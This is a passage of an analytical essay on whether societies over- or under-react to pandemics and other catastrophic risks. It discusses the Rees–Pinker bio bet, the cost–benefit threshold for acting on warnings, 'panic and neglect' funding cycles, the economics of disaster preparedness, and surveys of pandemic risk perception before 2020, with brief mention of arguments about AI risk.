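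Rees and Pinker set out their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that predictions of doom are easy to make and had all proved false. He thought that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon, and that few people want to cause senseless destruction and fewer still also have the skill to engineer a virus. Past bioterrorism supports him. In the best-known American cases, a cult poisoned 751 people without killing any, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. He also thought that a "moral market" distorts estimates of the odds, because people see pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive. Rees replied that in biotechnology, as in finance, one sudden loss can wipe out many years of steady gains, so the good years are weak evidence about the total risk.

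COVID-19 easily passed the threshold of a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so its outcome depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But he and Rees agreed that they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they put off settling. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they took the criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus because their original terms were too vague to settle the bet.

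In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks Rees deserved to win, checked the list and found that none of the 11 had made such a statement. He expected Pinker to win by default. When Ridley asked both men what they believed, Rees said the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker thought he had probably been wrong, and put the chance of a leak at 60%.

The evidence published since then has not settled the matter. In June 2025 an advisory group to the WHO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin, although China had not shared early genetic sequences or information about its laboratories' work and safety. In *COVID's origins*, an article for *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members added that certainty is impossible without more data. The economist Andrew Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*,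 multiplied four likelihood ratios to get odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of an accidental leak. That much confidence is hard to accept when each ratio is an estimate and a specialist panel leans the other way. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) treats a leak as the true origin. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reports that the argument resurfaced in July 2026 when Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries came out.

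Whoever wins, the bet gives little support to the view that fear of pandemics is exaggerated, because Pinker's doubts were about disasters that people cause. He agreed with Rees that natural pandemics are an ever-present and probably growing threat, and that the world had been underprepared. His "moral market" also describes commentators better than officials. Sencer and Bachelot each acted on a warning that came to little, and neither got much credit for being responsible.

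### Earlier technologies and AI

Early fears of trains and electricity were of local harm, though they are often cited against fear of AI as evidence that people have always predicted disaster from new technology. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, for example, remarked at a *New York Times* conference that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors worried, mistakenly, that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers had quite reasonable fears of electricity in 1889, after overhead wires electrocuted a lineman above a horrified crowd. It is hard to find any serious person who thought that railways would end the human race.

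Some modern technologies did attract predictions of apocalypse. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. There is no such consensus that AI is safe, and some of the most prominent researchers are alarmed. The "Y2K bug", which Pinker lists among the failed prophecies, does not clearly support either side. Many old computer systems stored years as two digits and might have failed in January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing them and little went wrong, which could mean that the precautions worked. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

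The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They argue that what a model can do in a laboratory matters less than how quickly businesses and public bodies adopt it, and that safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, society would therefore have time to respond, and governments should concentrate on resilience. They warn that drastic steps to prevent a hypothetical superintelligence, such as confining powerful AI to a few companies, could make things worse by concentrating power and creating a single point of failure. In a follow-up later that year, they stressed that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable.

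This argument is largely about adoption, so rapid gains in AI's abilities do not refute it, and it doesn't depend on counting old panics. Its weakness is that adoption may not be slow where it matters most. An AI company can use its latest model in its own research immediately, while a hospital can take years to approve a new system.

### When a false alarm is worth it

The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones described to Neustadt and Fineberg the reasoning behind the advisory committee's decision in 1976. The committee considered four possible outcomes, depending on whether a pandemic came and whether the government had a vaccination programme. Public health would suffer avoidable harm in only one of them, a pandemic without a programme. This reasoning favours a programme however unlikely the pandemic is, because the committee assumed that a programme had no downsides.

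The correction takes one line of algebra. Suppose that a disaster has probability *p*, and that a precaution costing *C* would avert a loss *L* if the disaster came. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* whatever happens. The precaution is worth taking when *C* < *pL*, which is the same as

*p* > *C*/*L*

If the precaution would avert only a fraction *f* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C*/(*fL*).

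Suppose that each precaution costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion. Acting on a warning is then worthwhile if the chance that it is correct is above 1%. If one warning in 20 is correct, a government that acts on 20 warnings will spend $20 billion and save $100 billion on average, a net gain of $80 billion, even though 19 of the 20 were false alarms. But it may look foolish for a long time. The chance that ten warnings in a row come to nothing is about 60%, so most health ministers who followed this policy through ten warnings would have spent $10 billion without averting any loss.

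A list of false alarms therefore cannot show by itself that people were too afraid. The same calculation gives some support to Sencer. About 500,000 Americans died in the 1918 pandemic. If vaccination could have prevented a tenth of that many deaths, it would have saved 50,000 lives, against about 20 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome. Counting only deaths, the programme was better than doing nothing if the chance of another 1918 was above 1 in 2,500. The threshold is higher if the programme is compared with storing the vaccine, because *L* then includes only the extra lives that an early start would have saved.

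The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies the same idea to AI. The worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that had called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering". Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. Dismissing the danger would therefore require extreme confidence, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to justify it.

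### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on a reliable estimate of *p*. When *L* is enormous, the threshold for *p* becomes tiny, and nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million for an event without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate such a danger and take cheap precautions, but it cannot justify expensive ones, because almost any story about the end of the world would pass the same test. If experts cannot or will not give a probability, *Reflections* suggests asking what one of Sencer's advisers asked at the time: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? In 1976 an honest answer would have given officials a reason to stop before December.

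*C* must also include the harm that precautions can do. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks, while criminal courts try hard to avoid false positives because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Vaccinating millions of healthy people lies somewhere between the two. Rees and Pinker worried that proof of a laboratory leak might provoke "crippling, overbroad regulation" of biotechnology and slow down medicine, when early death already takes 1.65 billion years of life every year.

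The simple rule also treats each alarm as separate, although people remember earlier ones. Hallett observes that closer surveillance for new infections produces more false alarms, and warns that these breed cynicism about more serious outbreaks. Such cynicism could reverse the result of the example above. If each false alarm made precautions 15% less effective the next time, because fewer people cooperated, the eleventh precaution would cost more than it could be expected to save. With a 5% decline, reaching that point would take more than 30 false alarms.

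There is little good evidence on which of these figures is closer to the truth. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that the programme "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Neustadt and Fineberg, writing soon afterwards, admitted that nobody had good information, but thought that the effect on the general public was small and might even prove positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time. They found that the officials and scientists who had run the programme were affected much more. More than a year later, they wrote, "cheeks flush, brows furrow, voices crack". A false alarm may therefore reduce officials' willingness to act more than the public's willingness to listen.

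## The view that dread and neglect go together

In 2009 British officials planned for a far worse pandemic than the one that came, and little more than a decade later the country was ill prepared for COVID-19. The first episode is hard to reconcile with the view that governments neglect pandemics, and the second with the view that they exaggerate them. Both are consistent with a third view, that governments can greatly fear pandemics and still prepare poorly for them. On this view, fear can even make preparation worse by drawing money to the current emergency.

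Dread and neglect could go together in at least three ways. They may alternate, with spending surging during an outbreak and falling afterwards (alternation). The public and novelists may imagine the disaster while the officials who set budgets neglect it because they have to answer for this year's needs (division). Or people may focus their fear on the most vivid version of a hazard and leave the duller versions without protection (displacement). People tend to group all three under the phrase "panic and neglect", but they lead to different predictions and call for different remedies.

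### The origin of "panic and neglect"

Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, told a conference in Oxford in 2015 that "what happens every time" with pandemics is "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". The Bank later set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, and its *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) used the same phrase in announcing the group's findings. The group's report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), defined the pattern as "throwing money and resources at the problem when a serious outbreak occurs" and then failing to fund preparedness once the headlines move on.

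Brookings credits the phrase to the group's chairman, Peter Sands, though Kim had used it two years earlier. Sands had also chaired the 2016 commission that asked for $4.5 billion a year, and the group included Dean Jamison, one of the economists who made the $500 billion loss estimate. So the slogan came from people who were trying to raise money, and from the same circle that produced the main numbers used to support the neglect view.

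The science journalist Ed Yong brought the idea to a wider audience. For his 2018 Atlantic article, *The Next Plague Is Coming. Is America Ready?*, he visited Kikwit, a Congolese city where Ebola had killed 245 people in 1995. The equipment meant to protect its doctors and nurses from infected blood had vanished. In a 2021 interview for WVTF's *Why we need to prepare for the next pandemic*, Yong said that experts had talked about a panic-neglect cycle for as long as he had covered the subject.

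Julie Gerberding, a former director of the CDC, recognised the pattern but preferred a milder description than "panic and neglect". At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019), she described a period of intense attention, investment and planning that relaxes into inattention, without necessarily any panic or neglect. Her version is easier to defend, because a burst of planning after an outbreak may be sensible, and a budget that has fallen since last year is neglectful only if it is also too small for the expected losses.

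### Alternation

The alternation between dread and neglect starts with fear. A MERS outbreak killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and in the first two weeks of June cinema visits were 52% lower than a year earlier. Tourist arrivals fell by 41%, and the central bank cut interest rates because it feared consumer spending would fall. Governments find it hard to ignore a public this frightened, so they provide emergency money.

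In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a paper about the environment, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the standard account of how public attention then moves on. He described five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and campaigners are concerned. A crisis then alarms the public, who are briefly euphoric about solving the problem. As people realise what a solution would cost, their interest declines. Finally, the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted by the political scientist Matthew Cahn).

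The last step takes place in the budget, which legislatures mostly approve a year at a time. A cut to a programme for a disease that nobody currently has will cause no visible harm that year. Gerberding said that money for exercising response plans is typically unavailable between outbreaks. Fear of a new disease can also undo preparations prompted by fear of an earlier one. Yong told Science Friday that the money committed after the West African Ebola epidemic gradually eroded, and that when Zika appeared, much of what had been meant for Ebola went to fight it. A mild pandemic may speed up the decline in funding, as the backlash after 2009 suggests.

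Downs based his cycle on his impression of a single issue. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested it more widely in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), using changes in the organisation of the US federal government as a measure of activity. Activity rose and fell at different times in different policy areas, and it peaked with public concern or just after it. This supports the view that governments respond to alarm. It is weaker support for the view that neglect follows when the alarm fades, because an agency founded at the peak can outlive the alarm. Ebola left behind a WHO emergencies programme and the vaccine coalition, and the 1918 influenza left New Zealand with a new Health Act.

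The best-known figures on pandemic funding come from Brookings researchers, who estimated how much foreign aid for health went to "global functions". These are activities that benefit many countries at once, such as vaccine research and pandemic preparedness.

| Year | Aid for global functions | Share of all health aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before the Ebola epidemic became widely known | $5.9 billion | 23% |
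| 2015 | $7.3 billion | 29% |
| 2017 | $7.0 billion | 24% |

The researchers concluded that the figures were consistent with panic followed by neglect. Pandemic money drove most of the rise, and donors did not sustain it. But the shares exaggerate the fall. They imply that total health aid grew from about $25 billion in 2015 to $29 billion in 2017, so the share would have dropped to about 24% even though spending on global functions fell by only 4%. That spending was still 19% above its 2013 level. Three data points can't establish a cycle, and these look more like a rise followed by a much smaller fall.

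The record for malaria is longer. Brookings cites 75 occasions between the 1930s and the 2000s, across 61 countries, when the disease came back after seeming to be under control. In most cases, policymakers had cut the funding. This is good evidence that governments cut programmes that are working, although a list of resurgences leaves out countries where malaria stayed under control, whether or not they kept funding their programmes.

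Alternating between heavy spending and neglect can leave a country poorly prepared even if average spending is adequate. Suppose preparedness loses a fifth of its value each year as masks expire and trained staff leave. A government that spends $10 billion after an outbreak and nothing for the next ten years will have about $1.1 billion worth of preparedness left when the next outbreak comes. If it had spent $1 billion every year instead, the total cost would have been the same, but it would eventually have between $4 billion and $5 billion worth at any time, about four times as much.

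### Division

Sands wrote on a World Bank blog that it is always easier to find money to respond to an outbreak than to prevent one, because some other health priority always offers more visible results. His working group made a similar point about finance ministries, noting that nothing happens when preparedness succeeds.

At a Nebraska hospital, for example, Phil Smith, a professor of infectious diseases, began pressing for a biocontainment unit in 2003, after SARS, and opened it in 2005. According to The Atlantic, it served mostly as an overflow ward until September 2014, when it was needed for Ebola. The head of emergency preparedness had kept it going on very little money. A financial review in 2013 would have found eight years of costs and no apparent benefit.

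In a democracy, public fear ought to correct this, because voters who dread a disaster can reward politicians who prepare for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do so for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters. They matched federal disaster spending in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, to test whether the president's party did better than usual in places that had recently received more money.

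Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. A county where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person gave the party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward of similar size. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

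That would be reasonable if preparedness didn't work, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its value. Counties that received 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage over the three years before an election averaged $47 billion, so an extra 1% nationwide would have prevented about $49.4 million of it. The extra 1% would have cost $6.7 million:

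$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle

A levee goes on working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which over the four years between elections come to factors of 1.26 and 1.17. Adding up all future cycles gives

$7.37 ÷ (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 figure is often quoted without its uncertainty. The standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the savings in a single cycle, so preparedness probably paid for itself, but it is unclear by how much. The $15 is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that governments may do the most urgent projects first, in which case the next dollar would save less. An estimate based on projects such as levees also should not be applied to laboratories.

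The result about voters transfers better, because voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They gave no credit for relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness benefits whole communities, as do disease-surveillance networks and stockpiles of masks. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them individually, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form. They found that projects begun and finished within one presidential term earned no more credit than others, which counts against the idea that voters simply credit the wrong president.

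Some later research is more favourable to voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that the public cares more about preparedness than legislators think. The two results are compatible, since people can tell a researcher they favour something and still not vote on it. But if Anderson and her colleagues are right, part of the problem lies with politicians, who underestimate voters' concern, and a politician who campaigned on preparedness might win more support than expected.

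Officials who put preparedness last may also have a good reason. Sands told the National Academies workshop that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 500 people and drawn a great effort in response, while malaria had killed 20,000 people there over the same period. A health minister who put malaria first would hardly be negligent. Annual deaths are a poor guide to a hazard with a large tail risk, but the minister has to answer to the families of the people dying of malaria.

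### The risk-perception paradox

Responsibility can also be divided between citizens and the state. In 2013 Gisela Wachinger and colleagues reviewed research on how people perceive floods, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and other natural hazards. They found that personal experience and trust in the authorities shaped perception most, and that people who saw a high risk often did nothing about it, which they called the risk-perception paradox. They suggested that these people accept the danger because they like living where they do, leave the matter to somebody else, or lack the means to act.

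Trust in the authorities bears on the second explanation. Wachinger, Keilholz and O'Brian (2018), in *The Difficult Path from Perception to Precautionary Action*, restate the finding that in some cases people who trusted the authorities perceived a higher risk but were less willing to protect themselves, because they were waiting for the authorities to act first. If the authorities are also waiting for public pressure, everyone can be worried without anyone preparing.

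*Risk, Transformation and Adaptation* reports a survey of 400 people in Auckland, a city built on a volcanic field, taken after a public education campaign. It found that 92% acknowledged that a volcano might affect them and 94% had not prepared, so at least 86% acknowledged the risk but had not prepared for it. Of the 376 who had not prepared, 237 did not intend to. However, acknowledging a risk is much weaker than dreading it, and the researchers attributed much of the inaction to unrealistic optimism.

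The Austrian homeowners in *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria* come closer to dread. The researchers asked people to rank statements about floods and looked for shared views. People who held one of these views saw floods as a serious threat to home and family, but believed that individuals could do little and that the dykes and reservoirs would hold. Only five people's rankings defined this view, so the study shows that it exists but not how common it is.

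The paradox is also an exception, since Wachinger and colleagues say that in most cases people who perceive more risk are more willing to act. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a 2026 review, found no consistent definition of preparedness across the studies that discuss it, which makes their evidence hard to combine. The safest conclusion is that fear helps, but that it doesn't reliably lead people to prepare when they think the job is someone else's or beyond them.

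### Displacement

Sands used behavioural economics to explain panic and neglect to the workshop. Faced with an improbable disaster, people either overreact or massively underreact, partly because they judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. This would explain both why fear fades and why people fear the wrong thing.

According to Healy and Malhotra's figures, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell by two thirds after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even as total spending on disaster preparedness doubled. Leaving aside grants to fire departments, the government spent $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election and 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. With those grants, most of which had to do with terrorism, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Fear of terrorism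 also led the federal government to buy drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox.

Pandemic planners may have made a similar mistake within their own field. In the early 2000s the CDC was watching Asia, where the bird flu virus H5N1 was spreading among poultry, while new strains of H1N1 were evolving in pigs in the Americas, as The Atlantic recounts. One of those strains spread to people in Mexico and circulated for months before American laboratories identified it in April 2009, in samples from two children in California.

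The H5N1 example is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. Specialists considered H5N1 the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and they had to focus their surveillance somewhere. Their wrong guess is evidence of displacement only if funding followed the vividness of the threat rather than its expected harm. The terrorism figures are better evidence because natural disasters had not become less dangerous after 2001.

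### What would count against this view

A sceptic will say that "panic and neglect" fits any history. Attention is bound to rise and fall with outbreaks, so anyone telling the story can call every high year panic and every low year neglect. A fire brigade also uses more water during fires, but that doesn't show that it neglects its work between them.

Much of the usual evidence is open to this objection. Late in 2006, for example, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as the top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign of fading interest, but the two questions differed, and residents might have had good reason to worry less once Congress had paid for repairs. The levees' earlier history is better evidence, because a loss of attention then could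 not be explained by the work being finished. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees, which was due to be completed in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

The way to answer the sceptic is to separate preparedness spending from response spending and decide in advance what would refute the claim. The claim that spending alternates between surge and decline can fail such a test. Healy and Malhotra found that after ordinary disasters, relief spending rose with the damage but preparedness spending did not rise measurably. The neglect view would predict this absence of a surge. Only exceptional disasters such as Katrina seem to set off the cycle of surge and decline.

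On the neglect view, preparedness funding should stay low before and after outbreaks, regardless of what people fear or which version of the hazard they have in mind. If societies instead exaggerate the risk of pandemics, both fear and precautions should exceed what the expected losses justify. The three mechanisms predict neither pattern.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
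| Alternation | Preparedness money rises soon after an outbreak and loses most of the gain within a few years, although the risk has not changed | The gain lasts, or there is no gain |
| Division | In quiet years the public is afraid but budgets stay flat; spending rises where budget-setters would bear the losses themselves | The public is not afraid in quiet years, or budgets follow its fears |
| Displacement | Spending is high for the most dramatic threats, while cheap, general-purpose protection runs short | Spending follows expected losses, or all kinds of protection run short together |

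Surveys from quiet years are especially useful for telling alternation from division, because alternation requires public fear to have faded by then, while division requires it to have lasted. With three mechanisms available, it is tempting to switch to another whenever one fails, so each has to be judged on its own evidence.

The distinction also affects which policies would help. If the problem is alternation, legislatures could commit money for many years at a time. For division, a better remedy is the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness's proposal that lenders, rating agencies and the IMF count a country's vulnerability to outbreaks when they assess its economy, which would give finance ministers a reason to fund preparedness even in quiet years. Neither reform would do much about displacement, because a government with a generous, permanent budget and a worried finance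 minister could still spend the money on the wrong disease.

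## How much people feared pandemics before 2020

Few surveys can show whether public fear of pandemics lasted between outbreaks, because pollsters mostly asked about pandemics when a disease was already in the news.

The longest American survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, whose interviewers read out a list of international concerns and ask whether each is a major threat to the country, a minor threat or not a threat. *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* (Poushter and Fagan, 2020) gives the share who called infectious disease a major threat.

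| Date | "Major threat" | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 66% | Year of the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters |
| 2014 | 52% | Ebola in West Africa |
| 2016 | 60% | Zika in the Americas |
| 3–12 March 2020 | 73% | COVID-19 spreading in the United States |
| 13–29 March 2020 | 84% | After the president declared a national emergency |

Pew interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone for the March 2020 figures. Up to 2016 it asked about "the rapid spread of infectious diseases from country to country", and in 2020 about "the spread of infectious diseases", so small differences between the years mean little. Pew ran the 2014 survey in August, before doctors had diagnosed a case in the United States, which may be why the figure looks low for an Ebola year.

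At least half of Americans called infectious disease a major threat each time Pew asked. But saying so didn't commit respondents to doing anything about it, and in March 2020 majorities said the same about eight of the eleven items on the list, including China's power and the state of the world economy. In 2016 disease ranked ahead of climate change (53%) but well behind cyberattacks (72%), and in 2014 it was level with tension between Russia and its neighbours. Before COVID-19, disease worried Americans about as much as other things in the news did.

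### Severe, likely or on people's minds

Someone who calls disease a major threat may mean that a pandemic would be terrible, that one is likely, or only that they have been hearing a lot about disease lately. Surveys in the Netherlands came closest to separating these meanings. *Monitoring of risk perceptions and correlates of precautionary behaviour* (De Zwart, Veldhuijzen and colleagues, 2010) reports seven online surveys of 3,840 people between March 2006 and March 2007, when H5N1 bird flu was spreading among poultry and killing people who caught it from birds. Of those surveyed, 91.8% thought catching bird flu would be serious or very serious, but only 0.7% thought they were likely to catch it, and 3% thought about it often or always.

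The 0.7% seems sensible, since nobody in the Netherlands caught bird flu during that year. As news coverage declined, people forgot much of what they knew about bird flu but still thought it was serious. Two national newspapers ran 257 articles on bird flu or a possible pandemic in the last ten months of 2006, 129 in all of 2007 and 14 in the first three months of 2008. Between the first survey and the last, the share of respondents who had received a lot of information about bird flu fell from 14% to 5%, and the share who could answer at least three of four factual questions fell from 43% to 22%. The share who thought the disease serious stayed between 90% and 94%.

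Those questions were about catching a disease from birds. Barr, Raphael and colleagues (2008), in *Pandemic influenza in Australia*, asked about a pandemic itself. They interviewed 2,081 people in New South Wales by telephone between January and March 2007, two years before a pandemic began. While 45.5% said they would be very or extremely concerned for themselves or their families if one occurred, only 14.9% thought one very or extremely likely, and 9.9% gave both answers.

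Londoners seemed far more pessimistic. For *Public Understanding of Pandemic Influenza, United Kingdom* (2006), Gupta, Toby and colleagues interviewed 216 people in parks, shopping centres, libraries and railway stations in March 2005, and 71% thought a pandemic was likely or very likely within ten years. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. The Australian question gave no time period, and people had to choose between "moderately" and "very" likely. Counting those who chose "moderately" brings the Australian figure to 51%. Only half of the Londoners could pick the right definition of a pandemic from a list of five, so some of the 71% may have been predicting something else.

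Living through one outbreak may have made people more likely to expect another. SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong in 2003. In a later survey there, described in de Zwart's doctoral thesis, 52% of respondents expected bird flu to start spreading from person to person somewhere within a year. That is a very high figure, given that specialists thought this was possible but could not predict when it would happen.

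### Imagined pandemics and real ones

The strongest evidence of dread comes from surveys that asked people to imagine an outbreak. Between 20 September and 22 November 2005, interviewers telephoned 3,436 people in Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain, Spain, Poland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong. De Zwart, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2009), in *Perceived Threat, Risk Perception, and Efficacy Beliefs Related to SARS*, used the answers to compare diseases. Respondents rated how serious each disease would be for them, from 1 to 10, and how likely they were to get it, from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score with a maximum of 5:

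threat = √(seriousness ÷ 2 × likelihood)

SARS scored 3.2 and a new type of flu 3.1, on the assumption that an outbreak had reached the respondent's country. A heart attack also scored 3.1, and a common cold scored 2.1. Respondents thought HIV was the most serious disease on the list, but it scored only 2.4 because few expected to get it.

Two years after the SARS epidemic had ended, people still found the disease as threatening as a heart attack. But the score measures only how people thought they would fare in an outbreak, which is just part of fearing one, and leaves out how likely they thought an outbreak was. Someone who thought a pandemic would be terrible but would never happen could score as high as someone who expected one that winter.

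De Zwart, Veldhuijzen and colleagues' *Avian Influenza Risk Perception, Europe and Asia* (2007), based on the same interviews, reports that 45% of respondents thought they would probably be infected if bird flu broke out in their country. The share ranged from 32% in Denmark and Singapore to 61% in Poland and Spain. Perceived risk was somewhat higher in Europe than in Asia, according to the article's main text and data, although its abstract mistakenly reverses the two. Asian respondents were also more confident that they could protect themselves, perhaps because they had seen their governments stop SARS. News that bird flu had reached Europe broke in October, partway through the interviews, and made no measurable difference.

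The interviewers also described an imaginary pandemic to respondents and asked what they would do (Sadique, Edmunds and colleagues, 2007, *Precautionary Behavior in Response to Perceived Threat of Pandemic Influenza*). Each respondent heard one of two versions, chosen at random. In the worse one, a tenth of the country had fallen seriously ill within five weeks and one person in a thousand had died. In the milder one, both figures were a quarter as high. About 75% of respondents said they would avoid public transport, 60% would shop only for essentials, and half would take leave from work.

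The choice of pandemic had no significant effect on what people said they would do, even though it meant roughly 60,000 deaths in Britain in one case and 15,000 in the other. They seem to have reacted more to the idea of a pandemic than to its size. How much at risk people felt also made little difference, except to whether they would avoid public transport.

Researchers disagreed at the time about how useful such survey answers were. Peter Doshi (2008), in *Popular and Scientific Attitudes Regarding Pandemic Influenza*, objected to an American survey that had asked people to imagine a "severe outbreak" of "a new type of flu". He argued that this wording probably made people picture something quite unlike an ordinary flu season, so their answers would be a good guide only if the next pandemic matched that picture.

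Swine flu, the next pandemic, caused less concern than Australians had predicted. In a national survey in August and September 2009, while the virus was circulating, 5% of Australians were extremely concerned that they or a relative would catch it, and 17% were quite concerned (Jacobs, Taylor and colleagues, 2010, *Factors Associated with Increased Risk Perception of Pandemic Influenza in Australia*). The total is about half the 45.5% who had said in 2007 that they would be very concerned. The two surveys asked different questions, and by the time of the second, people knew that most cases were mild, so calm was a reasonable response. The 2007 answers were also unstable. When Barr and colleagues tested their question by asking about 200 people twice within three weeks, only 39% gave the same answer both times. Many people apparently had no settled view of how much an imaginary pandemic would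 worry them.

Fear during outbreaks could be intense, but it faded quickly. In Ontario, the Canadian province that SARS hit hardest, the share of people concerned about the disease fell from 69% in early April 2003 to 37% in late May, according to the studies that de Zwart reviews. In Vietnam, 75% of respondents saw bird flu as a serious threat to consumers at the start of 2004, and 74% stopped eating poultry. By July, half of those surveyed thought bird flu was in the past, although the virus kept killing people there for years.

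*Who Cares?* (Davies and Meyrowitsch, 2021) reports on 222 questionnaires about pandemic influenza, collected from patients at four medical centres in two cities in England and Wales between 14 March and 18 October 2019. Patients with a chronic disease had a third of the odds that other patients had of rating their own risk as low compared with other people's. Their greater wariness was justified, since chronic illness makes influenza more dangerous, but the comparison cannot show whether either group was afraid. More than half of the people who received a questionnaire did not return it, and people at a doctor's surgery probably think about illness more than most. This small survey is therefore weak evidence of how the British public felt just before the pandemic, but there is little other evidence.

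### Business leaders and officials

Leaders in business and government did not rank pandemics near the top of the risks they faced either. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) came out in January, as the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan. For the report, people in the Forum's network scored 30 risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Infectious diseases ranked tenth by impact and did not make the top ten by likelihood, which included extreme weather, water crises and asset bubbles.

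The likelihood ranking is easy to defend, since extreme weather is certain in any decade and a pandemic is not. The impact ranking is harder to judge, because each respondent had to give one score to a hazard that includes both the swine flu of 2009 and the influenza of 1918. Respondents who scored a typical pandemic would have been right to score it fairly low, but they would have left out the rare, severe pandemics that account for most of the expected harm.

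Earlier reports in the series had ranked pandemics higher. Pandemics were among the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008, when bird flu was a concern, and in 2015, after the Ebola outbreak, infectious diseases ranked second. The Forum changed its categories, so the rankings are only roughly comparable. Still, the concerns of people paid to think about risk seem to have followed the news much as the public's did. Pandemics did not reach the top five by likelihood in any of the 14 reports from 2007 to 2020.

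### Pandemics in films and novels

Novelists and film-makers imagined pandemics much more vividly than respondents to these surveys had to. In *Outbreak* (1995), a monkey carries an African virus to a small Californian town, and the army prepares to bomb the town to stop the disease. The film took about $190 million worldwide. *Contagion* (2011), which follows a virus from a casino in Macau around the world, took about $136 million. Average ticket prices imply that American cinemas sold roughly 16 million tickets for *Outbreak* and 10 million for *Contagion*. Emily St. John Mandel's novel *Station Eleven* (2014), about travelling actors and musicians after a flu has killed almost everyone, was a finalist for the National Book Award and sold about 1.5 million copies.

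These figures show that pandemics were a familiar story, but they are poor evidence that people feared them, since millions of people enjoy films about alien invasions without worrying about one. Changes in what people choose to watch may be more informative. In December 2019 *Contagion* was the 270th most-watched title in Warner Bros.' catalogue. Early in 2020 it rose to second, behind only the Harry Potter films. Most of its audience had seen it as an old thriller until a real virus made it relevant.

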